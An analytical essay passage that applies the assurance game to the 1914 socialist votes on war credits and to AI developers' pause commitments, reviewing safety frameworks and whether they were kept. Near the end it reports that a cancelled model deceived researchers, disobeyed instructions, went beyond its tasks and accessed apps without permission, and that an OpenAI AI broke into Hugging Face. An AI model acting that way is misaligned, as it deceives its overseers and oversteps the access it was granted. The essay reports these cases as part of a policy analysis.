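The war involved more than two parties. Suppose there are six, and resistance works only if all of them join. The calculation for each party is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that all five others resist. If a party gives each of the others a 0.9 chance of resisting, and they decide independently, p is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59. This is below 2/3, so the party should support the war even though it considers every partner reliable. It would have to put each partner's chance above about 0.92 for resistance to be the better choice.

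Both assumptions in that calculation are strict. The parties read the same telegrams and each other's newspapers, so their decisions were not independent. If the other five were sure to act together, the chance of all five resisting would be 0.9. Resistance might also have continued without one of them. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least four of the five resisting would be 0.92, though each party might then be tempted to leave the resisting to the others.

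### Trust as an explanation of the 1914 vote

The sociologist Francisco Herreros built a formal model of the vote on war credits. *The Dilemma of Social Democracy in 1914* (Herreros 2003) argues that the German and French parties were pacifist but could not coordinate a joint refusal. A Spanish article, *Confianza y cooperación* (Herreros Vázquez), sets out the mathematics.

In this model each party is either "internationalist" or "chauvinist", and neither knows which the other is. A chauvinist party always votes for the credits. An internationalist party gets *a* if both parties refuse the credits and *b* otherwise. It loses *c* for voting against its government and *r* for voting against its own principles. It should refuse the credits if the probability that the other party is internationalist exceeds (c − r)/(a − b).

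The formula gives sensible results. A party that cares more about its principles than about its government's revenge has *r* above *c*, and refuses however little it trusts the others. Serbia's two socialist deputies behaved this way. A party with more to fear must trust the others before it will refuse, but it needs less trust the more a joint refusal would achieve. But the derivation assumes that an internationalist party will refuse. If two such parties each expect the other to give in, both can still vote for war credits, even though each knows the other hates the war.

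Herreros Vázquez is right that a vote for the credits does not prove that the deputies wanted war. But the model cannot show that they were pacifists, and the evidence for that is mixed. SPD deputies called for reconciliation with France in the Reichstag in May 1914, and at the end of August the party's executive agreed to press for mild peace terms for France. This shows goodwill towards the French, but it does not show that the deputies were willing to refuse money for the army after the fighting had begun.

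### Unequal costs, a few days and the fear of attack

The German party had more to lose than the French. Ugur Cinar and Cinar, in *The Second International*, criticise Herreros for treating the two alike. They point out that the German Social Democrats' membership fell from 13,147 to 6,225 within a year after they opposed the annexation of Alsace-Lorraine in 1870–71. In the 1907 election, after refusing to fund a colonial war in Africa, the SPD fell from 79 seats to 43. German employers also responded to the May Day strikes of 1906 by locking out at least 32,000 workers in four cities. French unions had had better results from striking.

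We can include this penalty in the table by taking half a point off each of the SPD's payoffs from resisting. The SPD then has to think the chance that the French will resist is more than 5/6, instead of 2/3, before resisting is the better choice. If we take off a whole point, the two choices are only equal even when the SPD is certain the French will resist. The French party's own payoffs have not changed, but it has less reason to resist because the Germans now need more trust in it before they will resist too.

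The parties also had only days to decide and little reliable information. Both parliaments voted on 4 August, so neither party could see the other's vote before casting its own. In the plain assurance game, voting in turn would have solved the problem, because the second party would have seen the first refuse and done best to refuse too. Herreros Vázquez shows that voting in turn helps less when the parties doubt each other's motives. A French refusal would have been an unmistakable signal, but the French would have risked it only if they already trusted the Germans enough.

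The model also explains why Müller's journey to Paris could not create that trust. The French could not tell whether the SPD meant to refuse the credits or vote for them, because it had a reason to send an envoy either way. Even if it meant to vote for them, it could say afterwards that it had tried everything. According to Herreros, Müller assured the French that the SPD would not vote for the credits if they did not either. The surviving accounts do not support so firm an assurance, and the French would have learned even less from a vaguer one.

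Müller learned in Paris that the French would probably vote for the credits. According to Ugur Cinar and Cinar, his report was a blow to the German deputies who wanted to refuse them.

A party's payoffs change if it believes its country is under attack. Suppose resisting alone now means occupation by a foreign army, so that its payoff falls from 0 to −4. The party then needs to be more than 6/7 sure that the other party will also resist. This is demanding, but the game is still an assurance game.

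The situation is worse if joint resistance loses value. If its payoff falls from 4 to below 3, supporting the war is the better choice whatever the other party does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If it falls below 2, both parties prefer supporting their governments to resisting together, which game theorists call a deadlock. A promise to resist can't help in a deadlock because neither party would gain from keeping it, even if the other did.

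France in August 1914 looks like one of these cases. The SPD did not have the votes to block the credits, so a French deputy who knew the SPD would vote against them would still have expected the German army to invade. Mulholland's argument about national defence implies that the leaders had accepted for years that an attack on their country would change the payoffs in the table. They had not worked out how much of their promise to each other would still hold then.

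### Which game fits 1914?

The assurance game fits the parties' behaviour in July fairly well. Jaurès's simultaneous strike, Jouhaux's reported offer to Legien and the talk in Paris of a joint abstention all depended on others acting too, and nobody involved seems to have hoped to gain from a neighbour's resistance. Guesde, who objected that the best-organised country would lose the war, feared resisting alone or being hurt more than the others.

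The assurance game fits much less well by 4 August. The French socialists told Müller that they could not vote against war credits if Germany attacked, and they did not make this conditional on the German vote. The SPD's leaders ruled out abstaining before Müller returned. In an assurance game, his news would have been the most valuable information they could get, and they would have waited for it.

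The votes cannot settle the question, because both games predict that parties with little trust in each other will support the war. Settling it requires knowing how the deputies would have voted if they had been sure that the other party would refuse the credits. A good record of the SPD's private meeting on 3 August would help if it showed members who favoured the credits saying that a French refusal would change their minds.

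By the spring of 1915, the German and French socialist parties had had months to exchange assurances through neutral countries, yet the majority of the SPD was still voting for war credits and the French party had ministers in the government. This counts against a lack of assurance as the main obstacle, though not decisively, because German troops were by then occupying part of France.

So the assurance game seems the better description of what most leaders wanted before mobilisation. After mobilisation, French and Belgian socialists probably preferred to support the war whatever the German socialists did. It is less clear what the German socialists preferred, partly because they disagreed among themselves.

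The table treats the SPD as one player with one set of payoffs, but its deputies disagreed. In the private vote, 78 supported the credits and 14 opposed them. Some of the 78, such as David, would have supported the credits whatever happened in Paris, while others might have followed the French. At least 33 of them would have had to change sides to produce a majority against the credits, so a French promise that persuaded only 30 of them would not have changed the party's public vote.

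The unions were actors too. Ugur Cinar and Cinar similarly criticize the political scientist Kenneth Waltz for treating each party as a single actor and not asking how its voters, members and unions had shaped its interests. They describe the German unions as obediently following the party, which is hard to reconcile with the veto the unions had won at Mannheim. But that veto strengthens their criticism of Waltz, because it shows that the unions could constrain the party.

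The 0 for resisting alone is also questionable. Herreros Vázquez reports that Luxemburg expected refusing the credits to hurt the SPD at first but help it later, when workers had tired of the war and remembered who had opposed it. Workers did tire of the war, and in 1917 the SPD's anti-war wing founded its own party. With hindsight, the 2 for supporting the war looks too high. But under Luxemburg's strategy, a party would risk suppression for the sake of workers' later gratitude, and would benefit only if it survived until then.

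### Two AI developers

The same table applies to two AI developers deciding whether to pause work on more capable models. Each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if both race. A developer that pauses alone loses its customers and its lead and gets 0, while the other gets 3 or 5. As before, whether that payoff is 3 or 5 determines which game they are playing.

For the developer that keeps going, that number depends on the profit from being ahead and the chance that its own system causes a disaster that harms it too. If the developer thinks the danger is small, being ahead is worth 5, and only enforcement will make it pause. If it thinks the danger is serious, being ahead is worth 3, and it would rather pause as long as its rival does. So two companies with identical finances could be playing different games because their leaders disagree about the risk.

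Some leaders of AI companies describe an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if the others do. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both answers. These statements are some evidence of what the leaders would do, but they have the same weakness as Müller's mission, because a developer that intended to race could also gain by making them.

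### How much danger makes a pause worthwhile?

Economists and philosophers have worked out more detailed versions of this table. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early one in 2016, in which competing teams choose once how much safety to give up for speed. They showed how competition, and knowing too much about a rival's progress, could make disaster more likely. In 2024 Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the race between states was a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

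The newer work is mostly about where one game turns into the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. It objects that this case may overstate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models two sides that each either build a superintelligent AI or hold off. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. Whoever is first either controls the system and wins, or loses control and ruins everyone. If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of ruin is below 10 per cent and an assurance game when it is above that. If ruin is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

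The post concludes that an agreement is feasible once the risk passes the crossover, but this doesn't settle how much trust the agreement needs. By the earlier calculation, using the post's own payoffs and with losing as bad as winning is good, a side facing a 12 per cent chance of ruin should hold off only if it is more than about 81 per cent sure that the other will. At a 20 per cent chance of ruin, it needs to be 44 per cent sure, or 62 per cent if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. The post is right that the fear of losing cannot turn its assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that fear can still make mutual restraint much harder to achieve.

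Readers of the post also questioned the nine-to-one ratio. One reader pointed out that a leader who expected advanced AI to cure ageing might value winning far more.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states instead of two companies, one of which may be ahead. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers, and that pausing carries none. Both states race if they fear catastrophe little compared with losing, and both pause without needing any assurance if they fear it greatly. In some cases between these extremes, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, and a joint pause is easier when the winner's prize is smaller.

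### Detection, numbers and falling behind

Each side in the table chooses once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model two firms keep developing until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, neither will go beyond a certain limit. If they learn of a stop only after a long enough delay, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.

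If each firm can suspect that its rival is a type that will never stop, the outcome depends on how much the firms trust each other. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is higher, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both possible, as in the assurance game. When trust is very high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

In this model, faster detection can help or hurt an agreement to stop. It encourages a firm to stop first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. But it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting to see whether its rival has really stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops. So at middling levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can destroy an agreement that a large improvement would restore.

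The trust required can be low. In one of the paper's examples, with a very high risk of disaster, a firm will join a simultaneous stop if it sees at least about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, provided detection is fairly slow. This threshold is far below the table's 2/3 because a joint stop in that example is worth more than eight times as much as racing, while stopping alone is only somewhat worse than racing. The table's payoffs are invented, so its 2/3 can't be used to estimate how much trust real developers would need.

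*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines almost the same question as this section, using a model in which firms can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. At low risk, the firms race. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. At high risk, racing at full speed regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

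In one example from the middle range, the leading firm would earn 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slowed down while its rival raced on, and 0.3448 if it raced too. That tiny difference is enough to make it race, though both firms would prefer to slow down together. At high risk, a leader can gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will. No socialist party had a comparable option in 1914, because restraint by one party did nothing to make that party safer.

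Secrecy makes cooperation harder in this model. A firm that can hide a new AI system until release can build up a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate risk, the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay between building and releasing a system is short enough.

More competitors make the outcome worse, as in the example with six parties, though for a different reason. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the industry's resources go into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off.

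Experiments have begun to test how players behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which two companies choose safe or unsafe development in each round. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the rules, an unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, and the race lasts nine rounds on average. Each round, taken alone, is a deadlock, since both companies earn more if both are unsafe than if both are safe.

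But unsafe choices add to the chance that a company loses everything at the end. Two companies that are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two that are always unsafe can expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of surviving. Mutual safety is therefore better once the risk of losing everything passes about 13 per cent. Falling behind drove players to unsafe choices, the finding that gives the first paper its title. This resembles the laggard's behaviour in Roussel's model, but a reckless company in the experiment ruins only itself, so the results cannot show how people would behave if one company's recklessness could ruin both.

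None of these models measures the payoffs of a real developer. They also treat each company or government as a single player, as Herreros does with the SPD, and most assume the players know how dangerous the technology is. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's capabilities, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

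## What have AI developers promised, and what happened when competition sharpened?

Since 2023, AI developers have promised to test their most capable models for serious dangers, to publish how they will respond and, in some cases, to stop if they cannot make a model safe. They have made nearly all of these promises to governments or the public rather than to one another.

As competition sharpened, two leading developers loosened their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But later in 2026 OpenAI delayed one model and cancelled the release of another, though this put it at some disadvantage.

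### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments brokered by the Biden administration and set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Among other things, the companies agreed to have insiders and outside experts test their models for dangers, publish reports on what new models could and could not do, and protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model.

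The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on the same subjects took effect.

The introduction gives companies a duty to make sure their products are safe before releasing them, but none of the eight points requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in its tests. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In September the White House (2023) announced that eight more companies had joined, and Apple followed in 2024.

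At the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from the following April that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Such access may be technically awkward to arrange in five months, so this may have been delay rather than refusal. Still, the developers had promised little, and the government requesting access was friendly to them.

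The second summit, at Seoul in May 2024, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed them, including firms from China and the Middle East, which the UK government called a world first. By February 2025, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) listed 20 signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris that same month.

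### The Seoul text under the five questions

The Seoul commitments do better than the Stuttgart resolution on only some of the five questions. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The text binds named companies, each with a chief executive and a legal address, which is a clear improvement on the 1907 pledge's reliance on "the working class". But it binds only those companies, and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model alarmed American investors in January 2025, had not signed when the list grew the next month.

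The duty to act begins when a model's risks reach a threshold at which they would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each company sets its own thresholds. Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition, although they had pledged to take advice from governments and other outsiders. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore have different duties, and one might have none.

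A company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This is more definite than anything in the Stuttgart resolution. But the company decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and a company that is optimistic about them will never have to stop.

The signatories also check their own compliance. They promise to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging the companies' risks and adherence to their own frameworks, so a company can comply by saying that outsiders take no part.

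The text sets no consequence for a breach. It also allows a company to change its approach as the science develops, provided it explains why publicly. A company could therefore raise a threshold it finds inconvenient, publish its reasons and still comply with the letter of the agreement. The companies at Seoul may have had more freedom than the parties at Stuttgart, because each company chose its own definition of the danger, while each party chose its own means of preventing a war.

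### What rivals have promised each other

The Seoul signatories agreed to one text, but each company made its promises separately to the two host governments and the public, and none took on a duty to another company. If Meta ignored its framework, Google would have no more right to complain than anyone else.

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the main body that rival developers have set up together. Amazon and Meta joined later. OpenAI describes it as a nonprofit through which the companies develop a shared understanding of best practices and "threat models", accounts of how somebody could use an AI system to do harm. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) mentions the Forum as one way OpenAI was working with competitors on cyber threats.

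In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is probably the nearest thing to a promise between competitors, but it covers only sharing information. The members did not agree to hold back any model or to adopt a common threshold. Like the International's Bureau in Brussels, the Forum can circulate information and make recommendations, but it cannot instruct anyone.

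OpenAI's 2018 charter included an unusual commitment to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. OpenAI made this promise alone and would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and it has continued to compete with all of its rivals.

### Three safety frameworks

The developers' most detailed promises are in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

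The three have much in common. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features that recur across companies include conditions for halting development and a procedure for changing the policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes, so the safeguards must be in place during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership "can approve or reject". A committee of the board oversees the decision.

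Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels" and recommends protections for each. In the February 2025 version, Google presented these as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The caveat drew little attention, but it left Google free not to follow the recommendations if its rivals didn't.

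These frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to a million dollars per violation. Under this approach, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies get the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

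But a company can keep its boldest promises in a separate document from the one it uses to comply with the law. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The parts of these promises that are hardest to keep therefore seem to fall outside the law.

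### Have the companies kept their promises?

The most systematic study covers the White House commitments. In August 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. The average score was a little over half, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

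This method measures disclosure as much as conduct. A company with excellent security gets a zero if it doesn't disclose it, though there are good reasons to keep security details private. Some signatories do not build frontier models, so parts of the rubric don't fit them well. The bigger limitation is that none of the eight commitments asked a company to give up a profitable release, so even a perfect score would reveal little about what the company would do if keeping a promise reduced its profits.

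Publishing a framework is the easiest Seoul commitment to check. METR's comparison covers twelve of the twenty signatories. By late 2025, months after the deadline, the other eight had published no framework, or none that METR counted.

In March 2025, Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model widely available without the safety report that normally accompanies a release. It published the report some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay a breach of the Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was keeping the commitments, and no body had the authority to settle the dispute.

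The companies have also reported on themselves. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of its progress on the Bletchley and Seoul promises, which was favourable, as one would expect. Anthropic was more forthcoming in October 2024, when it listed where it had fallen short of its first policy. It finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required.

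Anthropic judged that these lapses had put nobody at much risk, which seems fair. In response, it extended the three-month interval to six months, and it dropped the fixed margin because nobody yet knew how to measure it. These changes were defensible, but they also made the policy easier to comply with.

Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised the security standard it had to meet for the release. The change, made on 14 May 2025, meant that the company no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. Opus 4 was the first model to get Anthropic's "ASL-3" protections, a package of safeguards against theft and misuse, and the company announced at its release that they were in place. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing it hardly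 changed the risk.

That may well be correct. Anthropic had also applied the protections before establishing that the model needed them, because it could not rule out that it did. A cynical company would have been less cautious. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company changed a standard because the standard was wrong or lowered it to meet the release date.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

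Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, the company could release only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower once safeguards were in place. The framework made no exception for competitors' actions. Under the revision announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

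OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI presented the clause as a response to changes in frontier AI development. Presumably, the reasoning is that once a dangerous system is freely available, criminals will use it, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would protect nobody and would send its customers elsewhere.

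If so, the third condition is weaker than it looks, because it gets easier to meet as the rival's system gets more dangerous and OpenAI's own safeguards make less difference to the total risk. The fourth condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but if it means more protective than the rival, as it seems to, the least careful developer determines that minimum.

A single careless rival is also enough to trigger the clause, so the promise can lapse even if nearly every developer behaves well. If each of five competitors is 90 per cent likely to keep comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one does not is about 41 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the six socialist parties.

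Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Fortune (2025) that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Fortune also reported that critics objected to the new framework because it no longer required OpenAI to test whether its models could spread disinformation. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and for model behaviour.

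*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, focused less on the rival clause. It argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" in the first place, partly because it did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide. It also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities, though it would need an answer within 16 months.

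Without the clause, OpenAI would probably have faced the same temptation to lower its safeguards, and might have done so quietly. The clause requires OpenAI to announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But competitors also learn from it in advance that OpenAI's restraint depends on theirs, which gives any competitor that already doubts the others another reason to do so.

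### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's. The 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the pause requirement covered both development and deployment.

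The third version, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends the whole industry do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused development to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

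This is close to the argument for not resisting alone in 1914, but Anthropic also holds that pausing alone could be worse for everybody, not just for Anthropic. That could be true, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, and most do seem to see themselves that way. If they all act on it, none of them will pause.

Anthropic also made the change in advance, acknowledging that the situation described in its text "has not yet arisen" but calling it likely enough to prepare for. There were already signs, though, that the old promise would soon be harder to keep. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the policy's next threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult.

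Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments by making the change, and that some now regard all such promises by AI developers as worthless. Critics asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not. Some had understood the old policy as an unconditional promise, partly from conversations with Anthropic employees.

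A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger openly and press the US government to regulate. It therefore had a clause about rivals six months before OpenAI did, and its current policy is a little too generous in describing the old commitment as one made "without regard to" other developers.

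Anthropic seems to have withdrawn its promise rather than broken it. It had always called the policy a living document, it announced the change, and it is not known to have trained a model that the old rules forbade. But a commitment to pause matters only when a company would rather not pause. If the company can cancel the commitment just before then, people who relied on it are hardly better off than if the company had broken it.

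Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Under the third commitment, Anthropic will try to copy a rival's better safeguard where this is practical, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

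The second is a conditional commitment of the kind an assurance game calls for. But the two commitments leave a gap. If one competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic is neither safely in the lead nor surrounded by careful rivals, so neither commitment requires it to delay. Competition is sharpest in exactly this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments do not cover, and since April 2026 the policy has explicitly left it free to do so.

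Anthropic has also revised its definition of the trigger, the threshold for automated research, twice since February (in April and July). It admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were speeding up its research dramatically but something else was slowing it down, so that overall progress was no faster.

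Some of Anthropic's new requirements are stricter than its old ones. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a third party must review about once a year whether it has followed its own procedures. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its competitors are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. These measures would make a decision to race more visible, and perhaps more embarrassing, but would not prevent it.

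### When developers held back

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its framework. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

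OpenAI's AI had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although Astra was not involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its newest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it watched, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

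eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI now regarded its original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for systems that could hack on their own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes the revision that followed. This time the company was adding requirements. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards for release, and OpenAI launched it that month.

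Four weeks after that confirmation, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The New York Times reported that the model had failed to meet safety standards, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

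Gangwar (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

It is hard to identify which promise, if any, this kept. The 2025 framework tracked three abilities, and neither dishonesty nor disobedience was among them. The best candidate is the requirement for safeguards on models with dangerous cyber abilities, which also covered the risk that the model itself would misbehave. That requirement probably applied to GPT-6.1, because its predecessor was at the Critical level. OpenAI had also written in August that it now demanded stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.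 But the reports refer to a "bar" and to "standards" without identifying a clause that the model had failed to meet.

OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to cancel. Businesses would be buying this model to work unsupervised, and a model that lies about its work and opens applications without permission is a defective product. A second incident like the one at Hugging Face could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

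The August slowdown is better evidence that a promise had some effect. The framework named the trigger in advance and required safeguards during development, and OpenAI then spent time and money on those safeguards. It acted when it merely could not rule out the danger, although it could have spent those weeks disputing the test results. Here too, the promise matched the company's self-interest, because a model that can break into well-defended networks threatens the company training it. But without a written threshold, the people inside OpenAI who wanted to slow down would have had a harder time making their case. Even when no outsider can enforce a promise, it can help by settling in advance an argument that the cautious side might otherwise lose.

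Neither case shows what OpenAI would do if a promise clearly conflicted with its interests, for instance if a rival were about to overtake it and its model were dangerous to the public but pleasant to use. The rival clause allows OpenAI to relax its commitments in a similar situation.

Some delays follow government requests, so they are not evidence of the strength of voluntary promises. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.6, over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer.

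Better evidence may come from people with access to the companies. On the day the GPT-6.1 decision became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their case for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November the company began placing outside assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in its offices. The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include interviews with employees, a procedure for disputes and rules on what the assessors may publish. An assessor with that access in September might have been able to find out whether GPT-6.1 had failed a written standard or whether OpenAI's managers had decided that it would not sell.

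## What happens to a developer's promise when its government objects?

A developer can keep a promise that its government wants it to drop, but it may lose much more than the government's business, and a rival may take the contract. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. A year earlier, Google had dropped a pledge against building weapons without any known government threat.

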